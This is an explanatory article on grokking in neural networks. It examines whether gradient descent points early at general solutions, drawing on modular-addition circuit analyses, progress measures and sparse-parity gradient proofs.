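# Grokking and whether gradient descent points directly at highly capable cognitive structures

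## What grokking is and what question it raises

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training in which a network first learns to answer its training examples correctly while still failing on examples it has never seen. Much later, and rather abruptly, it starts to answer the unseen examples correctly too. Researchers at OpenAI reported the pattern in January 2022. They took the name from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who used "grok" to mean understanding something so fully that the observer merges with the observed. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), the team discovered grokking partly by chance, when a member went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. Automatic tests then showed that the network had become accurate on unseen data.

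The networks are tiny and the tasks are arithmetic puzzles. When researchers examined the inside of such networks, they found the general solution developing long before test results improved. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, inferred that training may build powerful abilities inside a network whose behaviour still looks simple. That inference combines several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

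### Networks, loss and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple connected units. Each connection has a number, called its weight, and the weights together determine the network's output for each input. A network with 400,000 weights therefore corresponds to one point, θ, in a space of 400,000 dimensions, and training moves that point.

Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the loss, L(θ), which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, gives how steeply the loss would rise for each weight if that weight alone increased slightly. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the direction opposite to the gradient, recomputes the gradient and repeats, often for many thousands of steps.

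A low loss on the training examples proves little by itself, since a network with enough weights can memorize the answers one by one. Researchers therefore hold back some examples as test data (many papers write "validation data") and never train on them. If the training loss keeps falling while the test loss rises, the network is overfitting. A network trained on clock arithmetic may correctly answer that 11 + 2 = 1 on a twelve-hour clock because it has memorized that sum or because it adds and wraps around. Researchers can only tell which by testing it on sums outside the training data.

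*A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) defines this contrast in terms of loss. A memorising solution is a setting of the weights whose loss matches that of the true rule on the training set but is far higher over all possible inputs. A general solution matches the true rule's loss on both, so the two kinds of solution have the same training loss.

Weight decay is a penalty that shrinks weights towards zero during training. In a common form, training minimises L(θ) + λ‖θ‖², where L(θ) is the training loss, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Weight decay keeps acting after the network has fitted its data, when the gradient of L is almost zero. A circuit is a part of a network that performs an identifiable computation. One network can contain two circuits for the same task, one that looks up stored answers and one that applies the rule,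 and its output mixes their results.

### The original experiments

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the input symbols. The networks had to fill in the blanks of a table, much as in a Sudoku. Each row stood for an element a, each column for an element b, and each cell held the result of an operation on the two. Every element was represented by its own abstract symbol rather than by digits, so the network could learn about the elements only from the equations in which they appeared. The networks were trained on a random share of the cells and tested on the rest.

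Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the training and test cells come from the same finite table. A network that fails on the test cells has therefore failed to capture the rule, whereas in many other tests the failure could also be due to an unfamiliar kind of input.

The best-known run used division modulo 97, which is division on a clock with 97 positions. The table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 cells, and the network trained on half of them. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Validation accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000. Validation loss rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000, then began to fall.

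Power and colleagues deliberately used no weight decay in that run, to show how late generalisation can begin. They used it in most of their other experiments, and on one task it more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most other adjustments they tried. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by contrast, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found no grokking in their own small transformers without regularisation, the family of techniques that includes weight decay. The two findings may not conflict, because Nanda and colleagues' standard runs lasted 40,000 steps, one twenty-fifth of the budget for the division run.

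Networks trained on less data took longer to generalize. Power and colleagues measured this with the group S5, which consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Carrying out one rearrangement after another gives a third, so the table of all pairs has 14,400 cells. With 25 to 30% of the cells in the training set, removing one percentage point of the data (144 cells) raised the median time to 99% validation accuracy by 40 to 50%. Over five points, that compounds to a five- to eightfold increase. The time to fit the training data changed little, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tending to fall as the training set shrank.

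When the network trains on a larger share of the table, the delay disappears, and training and validation accuracy rise more or less together. Grokking in these experiments is thus limited to amounts of data just above the minimum the network needs to generalise within its training budget. Anyone who extends the result to other networks has to ask whether they train in a comparable range.

Operations that give the same result when a and b are swapped tended to need less data. The network also learned a rule that divides when the second number is odd and subtracts when it is even. But on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the training examples and did not generalise within the budget of 100,000 steps, even with 95% of the table. The division run without weight decay first showed clear improvement at about that point, so a longer run might have ended differently. Still, the result is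 a reason not to assume that gradient descent finds a compact rule whenever one exists.

Power and colleagues also looked for traces of the rules inside their networks. For modular addition, a two-dimensional map of the output weights sometimes showed the numbers in circular order, and the order was clearer after training with weight decay. They did not work out what computation the network performed, but Nanda and colleagues later found that, for modular addition, it works by rotations around a circle.

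### Grokking and its neighbours

Zhao defines grokking as reaching near-perfect test accuracy (at time t_test) much later than near-perfect training accuracy (at time t_train). The measured delay depends on the accuracy threshold, since moving it from 95 to 99% can change both times. Zhao also warns against applying the word to every late improvement in a test curve, because three other phenomena produce similar curves.

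A phase change is a rapid improvement at one skill after a period of little visible progress, whether or not memorisation came first. Nanda and colleagues mention AlphaZero, a chess program that picked up many human chess concepts between training steps 10,000 and 30,000. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and has no fixed set of examples to memorise, so its quick gains are a phase change without grokking. Every case of grokking contains a phase change in test performance, but the delay after memorisation needs its own explanation.

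In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, observed this in image classifiers, both when they made the networks larger and when they trained a single large network for longer. The effect was strongest when they deliberately mislabelled some of the training images. The error peaked around the point where the network could only just fit its training data. Before the peak, such a classifier already recognises many new images, whereas a grokking network stays near chance on new cells throughout its plateau. The two phenomena are not entirely separate, however. The validation loss in the division run did fall a second time, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes earlier work that connects the two phenomena and produces grokking by varying the size of a transformer.

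*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines emergent abilities as those that smaller models lack and larger models have. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, mainly three-digit sums, until the version with 13 billion parameters (weights). When performance is plotted against scale, each point on the curve is a separate, finished model, so a jump between two points gives no direct information about what the gradient did while either model was being trained.

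The division run is evidence against grokking being an artefact of how answers are scored, an explanation that has been proposed for emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Schaeffer and colleagues' objection that scoring answers as simply right or wrong can create an apparent jump, while finer measures such as the loss improve smoothly with scale. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), accepts that finer measures smooth out some jumps but reports that others persist. In the division run, the validation loss, a fine-grained measure, got worse for most of the plateau, so changing the test score would not have revealed steady improvement there. Any such improvement was visible only from inside the network.

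### Four claims in one sentence

Researchers disagree about what a network does during the plateau. One view, which Bertolotti and Cazzola call stumbling in the dark, is that it drifts among equally good memorising solutions until it happens upon a general one. Another is that it moves towards the general solution all along. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) still calls the question open and treats the delay as a search for the right subspace, a restricted set of directions in which the general solution lies. Starting the network near that subspace, with nothing else changed, cut the median time to grokking from 64,050 steps to 150. This links the delay to the distance the network has to cover, but doesn't show whether an ordinary network's gradient points in the right direction from the start.

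Mikhail Samin raised that possibility for far more powerful systems: "Gradient might be immediately pointing at some highly capable cognitive structures!" Samin is listed as an author on the *Agent Foundations* page of LessWrong, a forum with much writing on alignment, and marked the thought as uncertain and dependent on how general grokking is. The argument around it needs four claims, about direction, progress, order and transfer.

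The first two become precise with the help of a progress measure, P: a quantity, read from inside the network, that tracks how far a mechanism has formed before behaviour shows it. Let P increase as the general solution takes shape. It is convenient to replace the separate steps of gradient descent with a continuous motion called gradient flow, which *On the Stability and Convergence of Flow Map Training* (2026) describes as the limit in which the step size goes to zero. The weights then move according to

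dθ/dt = −∇L.

When the weights move a little, P changes by the dot product of its own gradient with that movement: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. *Implicit Bias via Spectral Neural Networks and Non-linear Matrix Sensing* (2024) uses the same rule to follow a loss along gradient flow. Applied to P, it gives

dP/dt = ∇P · dθ/dt = −∇P · ∇L.

The general solution grows whenever the downhill direction for the loss has a positive component along the uphill direction for P. The direction claim is that this component is positive at the start of training, while the weights are still random. The progress claim is that it stays positive while test performance is flat.

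A positive dot product in a single run is weak support for the direction claim, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular and their dot product is positive about half the time. The claim is meaningful only if the dot product is positive across many random starts, or if a proof shows why it must be.

Even when both claims hold, they leave the outcome open. Consider an invented network with two weights, both zero at first: m, the strength of a lookup table, and g, the strength of the general rule. On training examples its output is m + 0.1g, on unseen examples only 0.1g, and the right output is always 1. With the loss ½(1 − m − 0.1g)² and with P = g, gradient flow gives

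dm/dt = 1 − m − 0.1g and dg/dt = 0.1 × (1 − m − 0.1g).

The general rule grows from the start and never stops, so the direction and progress claims are both true. But the lookup table grows ten times as fast and removes the error that drives the growth of both. In the limit, m reaches 0.990 and g only 0.099, and the output on unseen examples is 0.01 where it should be 1. If we change the factor 0.1 to 10 throughout, the sign of dP/dt stays the same, but the rule dominates from the start and the output on unseen examples rises to 0.99. The two cases differ in the relative speed of the two solutions, which can't be determined from the sign of dP/dt.

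The order claim, about which solution controls the network's output first, therefore needs its own evidence. Grokking runs are by definition those in which the memorising solution does so first, so they can't establish that gradient descent generally works in this order. A network can also have a well-formed general solution and still give poor answers. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes between fitting the data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy. In the simple model it analyses, the useful part can be almost complete while leftovers from fitting irrelevant detail still keep test accuracy down.

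Two features of real training complicate the formula. With the weight-decay penalty from above, the weights descend on L + λ‖θ‖², and the growth rate becomes

dP/dt = −∇P · ∇L − 2λ ∇P · θ.

The first term comes from the data and the second from the penalty. Late in the plateau, when the training loss is almost flat, a rise in P may be due in large part to the second term, which would make it poor evidence that the data had pointed towards the general solution from the beginning. Power and colleagues, like Nanda and colleagues, also used variants of the Adam optimiser, which rescales the step for each weight separately. The movement of the weights then differs from −∇L, so a faithful test has to take the dot product of ∇P with the optimiser's actual steps.

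Samin's sentence also depends on the transfer claim, which is that what holds of the general solution in small tasks also holds of highly capable structures in large models. A highly capable structure is a mechanism that supports general-purpose reasoning or planning across many tasks, which is much broader than one rule for one table. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks at the University of California, San Diego, told Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" beside the range of tasks that networks now perform. The direction claim is also hard to test in large models. Nanda and colleagues could define their progress measures because they had first worked out the full finished algorithm. To test the claim for a planning mechanism in a large language model, researchers would need a comparable P, and so a comparably exact account of the mechanism.

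## Evidence from reverse-engineered networks

Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small trained transformer and worked out the exact algorithm it uses to add two numbers modulo 113. They then measured how much of that algorithm was in place at each point in training.

### Addition by rotation

The network had one layer. Its embedding matrix turned each input number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads combined the lists for the two inputs, 512 neurons processed the result, and the output weights scored each of the 113 possible answers. The training set contained about 3,830 (30%) of the addition table's 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells. Nanda and colleagues set weight decay to 1 and trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Each epoch was one step of gradient descent. The network grokked after about 10,000 epochs.

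The fully trained network adds numbers by combining rotations. Each number a corresponds to a rotation by the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers wind around the circle before they return to the start. Rotating by the angle for a and then by the angle for b gives the angle for a + b. Because a full turn changes nothing, the sum automatically wraps around at 113.

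A network can store a position on a circle as two coordinates, a cosine and a sine. The computation then has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b).
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values in pairs and combine the products into the coordinates of the sum. If x is the angle for a and y the angle for b, the rules are cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
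3. For each possible answer c, the output weights turn the result back through the angle for c. This gives cos(w_k(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.
4. The output weights add up these values over several frequencies to get the score for c.

A smaller clock shows why one frequency is not enough. Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the right answer is 1. With k = 1, the number 3 is a turn of 154.3° and 5 a turn of 257.1°. Together they make 411.4°, which is 51.4° past a full circle and so the position of 1. The seven possible answers score as follows:

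| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the neighbouring answers 0 and 2 score 0.62, fairly close to the right answer's score. The other two frequencies give those answers low scores, and when all three frequencies are added, the right answer scores 3 and every other answer scores −0.5.

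On a clock with 113 positions, wrong answers that score almost as high as the right one are a much bigger problem. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. At frequency 35 the same answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores clearly separates it from the right answer. A clock of 113 has 56 distinct frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five, which they called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

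### Checking the algorithm

The pattern appears throughout the network. The embedding had appreciable strength at only six frequencies, including the five key ones. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. A weighted sum of five cosines, one per key frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

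A network could contain such patterns without depending on them, so Nanda and colleagues also performed ablations, in which a researcher removes part of a network's computation and measures how its performance changes. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%. They also blocked the ten directions through which the neurons act on the scores (a sine and a cosine for each key frequency), and the loss rose from nearly zero to 5.27. That is worse than the loss of 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

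Four more runs from different random starting weights produced the same algorithm, each with three or four key frequencies that differed from run to run. Transformers with two layers, other moduli or other shares of the data also learned it. Those that saw at least 60% of the table generalised at once and never grokked, so the algorithm is not limited to networks that memorise first.

Other kinds of network also learn it. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) traced it step by step through a network that reads its inputs one after another. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared a transformer with two plain multilayer networks, which have no attention heads, and found that the trained embeddings of all three were concentrated on a few frequencies. The top five frequencies held 98.5% of the embedding's strength in the transformer and about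 75% in the plain networks, based on one run of each.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, the method that turns errors into weight changes. On addition modulo 31, every rule that produced grokking led to the same frequency-based algorithm. One of them was deep feedback control, in which a controller pushes the network's output towards the right answer and each layer learns from that correction, not from the loss gradient. Its training signal may well resemble the gradient, but the result is still a reason for caution, because we can infer little about what the loss gradient contained at the beginning of training from finding this algorithm at the end.

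### Restricted loss, excluded loss and three phases

Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two progress measures for following the circuit through training. Both start by writing the network's scores for all pairs (a, b) as a sum of waves in a and b.

Restricted loss is the network's loss after removing everything from its scores except the constant part and the waves cos(w_k(a + b)) and sin(w_k(a + b)) at the five key frequencies. It estimates how well the network would do if the general circuit alone produced its answers, and it falls as the circuit improves.

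Excluded loss is the reverse: the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread across all frequencies, so deleting the five key ones should do little damage. But if the network computes its training answers by rotation, the deletion ruins them. A rise in excluded loss therefore means that the network relies more on the general circuit, even for examples it has already memorised.

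From epoch 0 to about 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fall together, while restricted loss and test loss stay high. Nanda and colleagues call this phase memorisation. The network fits its training data without the frequencies it will eventually use.

Circuit formation follows, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The network changes how it produces answers that it already gets right. Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, but training loss and test loss both stay flat, so the change is not visible in those two curves.

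The jump in test performance comes during cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling, and the weights shrink sharply as the memorising solution disappears. Until then, the memorised part of the scores had outweighed the general part on unseen examples. Nanda and colleagues showed this directly by keeping only the network's key frequencies, which made it more accurate. So the sudden improvement in this run marks the removal of the memorising solution, some time after the general one had become usable.

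### How far this supports the direction and progress claims

If the progress measure P is restricted loss with its sign reversed, the evidence supports the progress claim well. P rises while test loss is flat, excluded loss confirms the trend using a different calculation, and the four other runs went through the same three phases at somewhat different times. This pattern would not appear if training had moved randomly among memorising solutions until it happened to reach a general one.

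The sum of squared weights falls throughout circuit formation, and Nanda and colleagues inferred from this that weight decay probably drives the circuit's growth. If so, the growth provides little evidence about the first gradients.

The two measures do not support the direction claim. Restricted loss stays high during memorisation, and Nanda and colleagues describe the key frequencies as unused in that phase. The measures do not refute the claim either, because both are calculated from the network's output and would miss structure in the weights that does not yet affect it. A third measure, the Gini coefficient, shows how unevenly the weights are distributed over the frequencies. It stayed roughly flat during memorisation in the main run but rose slowly in the other four.

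Two studies from 2026 looked at the weights more closely and found structure during memorisation. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained a plain network with 256 hidden neurons on 30% of the table for addition modulo 97. He saved a copy when training accuracy first reached 99% and accuracy on unseen pairs was still near zero. For each neuron, he measured the dominant frequency and the phases of its waves (how far each is shifted along the number line), then replaced the weights with perfect waves with the same frequency and phases. The rebuilt networks answered a substantial share of the unseen pairs correctly. Swaroop's most striking figure, a rise in accuracy from 0.40% to 95.8%, comes from a different test, on networks that had finished training with 30% wrong labels and never generalised.

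The rebuilding step itself supplies much of the solution. Swaroop also built networks from scratch, choosing phases at random except that each neuron's output phase had to equal the sum of its two input phases. With 256 neurons, these networks reached about 98% accuracy. The half-trained network therefore mainly has to supply this relation between phases, which seems to hold in many neurons by the time memorisation is complete. He also applied the procedure to random weights, to rule out that it creates the accuracy by itself. A copy saved at the end of memorisation can't show when the relation began to form, but it places the start of the general solution earlier than restricted and excluded loss do.

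*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for a two-layer network trained on 75% of the pairs modulo 23. During memorisation, all the frequencies in a neuron grew, at different speeds, and together formed a distorted version of the Fourier solution that fitted only the training data and its mirror images (5 + 3 where the network had seen 3 + 5). Despite the apparent contradiction, this may be compatible with Nanda and colleagues' account, in which the key frequencies play no part in memorisation, because the networks differ in architecture and data, and a frequency can grow in the weights before it contributes anything useful to the output.

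### Initial weights and the winning frequencies

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues raise a difficulty for any version of the direction claim. A circuit with several parts lowers the loss only when the parts work together, so before any part exists, no gradient should favour building one. Their preferred explanation borrows from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a random network already contains small parts that happen to be well placed for the task. Random weights would then contain faint versions of many circuits. The gradients for useful circuits would point the same way on average, while those for useless circuits would cancel out. They offered this as speculation, and it comes close to restating the direction claim. Later work tested whether the starting weights determine which frequencies the trained network uses.

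He and colleagues derived equations for the early growth of one frequency in one neuron. Let α be the size of that frequency in the neuron's input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D the mismatch between their phases. While all weights are small,

dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D,

where p is the modulus. The product αβ expresses Nanda and colleagues' difficulty exactly: if both parts are zero, nothing grows. Random starting weights make both slightly larger than zero, and each then speeds up the growth of the other.

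This mutual reinforcement favours whichever frequency starts larger. Suppose two frequencies in a neuron have no phase mismatch, α = √2·β in both, and one starts twice as large as the other. The equations then reduce to dβ/dt = 2pβ², so β diverges to infinity in a time inversely proportional to its starting value. When the larger frequency reaches infinity, the smaller has only doubled. In a real network the approximation breaks down long before that, but by then the gap is wide. He and his colleagues proved that among frequencies of equal starting size, the one with the smallest phase mismatch comes to dominate the neuron.

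When starting phases are random, the factor cos D is negative about half the time, and those frequencies shrink at first. Averaged over random phases, the initial growth rate is zero. The phases then turn towards alignment, cos D becomes positive and growth begins. If P is the total size of the frequencies, the direction claim is not strictly true at the first instant, but becomes true soon afterwards.

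The proof by He and colleagues covers training on the complete table, with a simplified neuron. No pairs are left over for testing, so memorising and generalising amount to the same thing, and the proof does not show whether the gradient points towards one or the other. The same limitation applies to *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026), which proves that a related network with vanishingly small starting weights learns the frequency components greedily, each one lowering the normalised loss by 1/p. The paper states that its results are not about grokking.

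*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case that matters. They derived the main terms of the early gradient from the statistics of the training data, without assuming that frequencies were important. Each frequency again grew on its own, and weight decay acted as a threshold that only well-placed frequencies passed. They then extended the result to training on part of the table with some wrong labels. The early gradient there contains the same frequency-building term, reduced in proportion to the share of wrong labels, plus an error that averages to zero over random choices of training set.

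This is the most direct support for the direction claim among the studies of modular addition discussed here. However, if the starting weights are small, the error in any single run may be much larger than the frequency-building term. That term is proportional to the square of the starting weights, whereas Wang and colleagues' limit on the typical error is, for most kinds of neuron, proportional to the weights themselves. A gradient can therefore point towards the general solution on average while chance features of the training set dominate its first steps, which would fit with networks memorising first. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the neurons that grew were those concentrated on one frequency, and they grew at the same time as accuracy improved, so these runs do not show the long lead that Nanda and colleagues saw.

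The experimental evidence on starting weights comes mainly from Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*. They trained networks with a shared embedding, in which three to five frequencies typically remained strong at the end while the rest faded to almost nothing. Across 10 starting embeddings with 50 runs each, a frequency's initial strength correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived. They got stronger evidence of a causal role than this correlation by changing the strength of individual frequencies before training. A frequency raised far above the others survived almost every time, and one reduced far below the average rarely survived.

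Weight decay made the frequencies shrink in the first four steps, but those that shrank least were also more likely to survive. In the growth equation for P, the total rate was negative, though the contribution from the data may already have been positive for the eventual winners. A simple classifier using initial strength and early change separated survivors from the rest with 83.8% accuracy. This is impressive only if its test contained similar numbers of survivors and failures. On a clock of 59, which Ding and colleagues used in one experiment, there are 29 frequencies, so if three to five survived, always predicting failure would be right 83 to 90% of the time. In another experiment, the network sometimes revived a frequency that had started at almost zero, so the starting weights don't completely determine which frequencies survive.

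Competition between frequencies within each neuron does not explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer kept only five of 56 frequencies. In He and colleagues' networks, every neuron ends with one frequency, but different neurons end with different ones, and all 11 frequencies remain in use. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) likewise finds that neurons are spread evenly across the frequencies. Ding and colleagues found that more frequencies survive when the embedding is wider, which suggests that a shared embedding has limited room for them.

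Not every neuron settles on a frequency. In *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, Memana (2026) proved that a lone ReLU neuron, trained on the full table without weight decay, has a positive probability of ending with its strength spread equally over all frequencies. It can switch off permanently, or stay active and memorise one cell of the table. This rules out the general claim that gradient descent drives each neuron towards a single frequency from any random start. It doesn't show that large networks fail, because one neuron could never solve the whole task.

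### Other algorithms and the problem of hindsight

Memana credits Zhong and colleagues (2023) with showing that networks can do the same addition task in two distinct ways, the Clock (described above) and the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on circles, but it adds the two positions as arrows instead of multiplying their coordinates. The combined arrow lies along the line halfway between a and b, and its length is 2|cos(w_k(a − b)/2)|. If a and b are almost opposite each other, the arrows nearly cancel and that frequency provides hardly any information.

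The two-layer networks studied by He and colleagues share this weakness. Each neuron's contribution contains the factor cos²(w_k(a − b)/2), which leaves false peaks at 2a and 2b even when all frequencies are present and the phases balance. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, their formula gives the right answer, 1, a score of 2.5 in suitable units. The wrong answers 6 (2 × 3) and 3 (2 × 5 − 7) score 0.75, and all others score −1. The network still answers correctly, but its scores depend on a − b as well as a + b. Restricted loss keeps only waves in a + b, so it would discard part of what such a network computes.

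According to Sager and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues found that changing the architecture, training settings or random start can switch a network from one algorithm to another. Sager and colleagues looked for the alternative algorithm in their own networks and did not find it under any learning rule that produced grokking. They also cite Chughtai and colleagues (2023), who studied networks trained on group operations, a class that includes modular addition. Those networks' circuits can be described with group representations, which translate the elements of a group into matrices much as the Clock translates numbers into rotations. The representations a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, varied between runs. "The general solution" in the direction claim therefore refers to a family of solutions. The evidence from small networks suggests that training often leads to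 a member of this family and that the random start influences which one.

This variety complicates the use of progress measures. Nanda and colleagues chose their five key frequencies by examining the finished network, so nobody could have computed restricted loss during the original run. As a partial remedy, they describe calculating excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, which produces curves that look broadly similar. This version does not require knowing the key frequencies in advance, but it still assumes that the network will use frequencies.

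In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the more basic criticism that existing measures describe properties of the weights that weight decay produces, without proving that those properties are necessary. Nanda and colleagues' ablations partly answer this by showing that the finished network needs its key frequencies, but they don't show that every network must pass through the same stages.

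Sager and colleagues' results show that computation can become concentrated in fewer neurons as a network groks without this being part of the general solution. In their standard networks, nearly all neurons had similar influence when the networks first fitted the training set. By the time test accuracy reached 95%, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 60% of the neurons. But when they equalised the size of the learning signal for each neuron, the network grokked with the same algorithm and 99% participation. Concentration can therefore mislead as a progress measure, even though it happens during the delay and can be measured without knowledge of frequencies.

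Gu and colleagues propose a simpler measure, the average distance between the embeddings of neighbouring numbers, and report that it changes almost exactly in step with the test loss. This makes it convenient for monitoring but of little use for the progress claim, because a measure that moves with the test loss cannot show growth that happens before the test loss falls. Restricted and excluded loss do show this earlier growth, but Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict from these curves when the jump would occur.

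## Proofs about what early gradients contain

Nanda and colleagues were puzzled that gradient descent could begin to build a circuit whose parts help only once they are all in place. Sparse parity is a good task for studying this because its solution has k parts that are useless on their own, and researchers can calculate some of its early gradients exactly.

### Sparse parity

Each input is a string of n bits, and each bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is the product of the bits at k fixed positions, which the learner isn't given. With n = 50 and k = 3, the label might be x₄·x₁₇·x₃₂, and the other 47 bits would be irrelevant.

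Finding two of the three bits does not improve a learner's accuracy. The product x₄·x₁₇ matches the label only when x₃₂ is +1, which is half the time. A guess with one wrong bit, such as x₄·x₁₇·x₂₀, also matches half the time. Only the complete set does better than chance, so the accuracy of a wrong guess does not depend on how many of its bits are right.

In principle, a few dozen labelled examples are enough to identify the right set of bits, because there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 bits out of 50 and each example rules out roughly half of the remaining candidates. If the labels contain no errors, Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, finds the set quickly. Gradient descent is at a disadvantage because it works with averages over examples.

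The statistical query model describes this disadvantage. A learner in this model queries the average of some function of the inputs and labels, rather than seeing individual examples, and each answer may be wrong by up to τ. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that one query can detect only about 1/τ² parities, because different parities are uncorrelated. A learner that makes T queries therefore needs T/τ² to be at least of order nᵏ, which requires many queries or very accurate answers. Gradient descent is subject to the same limit when its gradients are noisy.

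The limit applies to the family of parities as a whole, so it doesn't rule out that a particular parity is easy to learn. According to *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* (2026), Shoshani and Shamir proved in 2025 that gradient descent on ReLU networks with one hidden layer fails for any fixed parity. Their result presumably concerns larger parities, because Barak and colleagues successfully trained such networks on parities of two to four bits.

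### The Fourier gap

Barak and colleagues' main idea is that the average gradient at the start of training already distinguishes the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones. Their simplest example is a single ReLU neuron, which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. All its weights start at 1. The loss is −y·ŷ, where y is the label and ŷ the output, so it falls when the two agree in sign. The gradient for weight i is then

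−E[y · xᵢ · 1(x₁ + … + xₙ > 0)],

where E is the average over all inputs and the last factor is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise.

If bit i is relevant, y·xᵢ contains xᵢ twice, and since xᵢ² = 1, it reduces to the product of the other k − 1 relevant bits. If bit i is irrelevant, y·xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. The sign of the sum is a majority vote among all n bits, and it correlates more strongly with a product of k − 1 bits than with a product of k + 1.

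Five bits are enough to see this. Let the label be x₁·x₂, so n = 5 and k = 2. For weight 1, the remaining product is x₂ alone. This bit changes the majority only when the other four are split two against two, which has probability 6/16 = 0.375. The average of x₂·1(sum > 0) is half of that, 0.1875. For weight 3, the remaining product is x₁·x₂·x₃, and there are four cases:

| Number of +1s among x₁, x₂, x₃ | Settings (out of 8) | Product | Chance that the sum is positive |
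|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 3 | +1 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The average is (1 − 9/4 + 3/4)/8 = −0.0625. A step of gradient descent therefore raises weights 1 and 2 by 0.1875 times the step size and lowers the other three by 0.0625 times the step size. If the progress measure P is the sum of the two relevant weights, dP/dt is 0.375 at the start, so the direction claim holds even though this neuron cannot compute the label by itself.

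The Fourier gap is the difference in size between the gradients on relevant and irrelevant bits, here 0.125. The name comes from Fourier analysis of functions of bits, which breaks them down into products of bits, much as sound breaks down into pure tones. For large n the gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), so every additional relevant bit reduces it by a factor of about √n. To see the gap through the random variation between examples, a learner needs a number of examples that grows as one over its square. For n = 50, leaving out constants, this gives:

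| Relevant bits, k | Gap | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.02 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 6 million |
| 10 | 0.00000002 | 2 quadrillion |

The constants help somewhat. The exact formula requires an odd n, and for n = 51 and k = 10 it gives a gap of about one in a million, which would take about a trillion examples to detect. The gradient on a relevant bit is still 4.6 times as large as on an irrelevant one, so the average gradient still points the right way, but it is far too small to notice in an ordinary batch, the random sample of examples used to estimate the gradient at each training step. The statistical query limit also means that no cleverer use of noisy gradients could do much better than trying every set of k bits, so for large k, a gradient that points at the solution saves little work.

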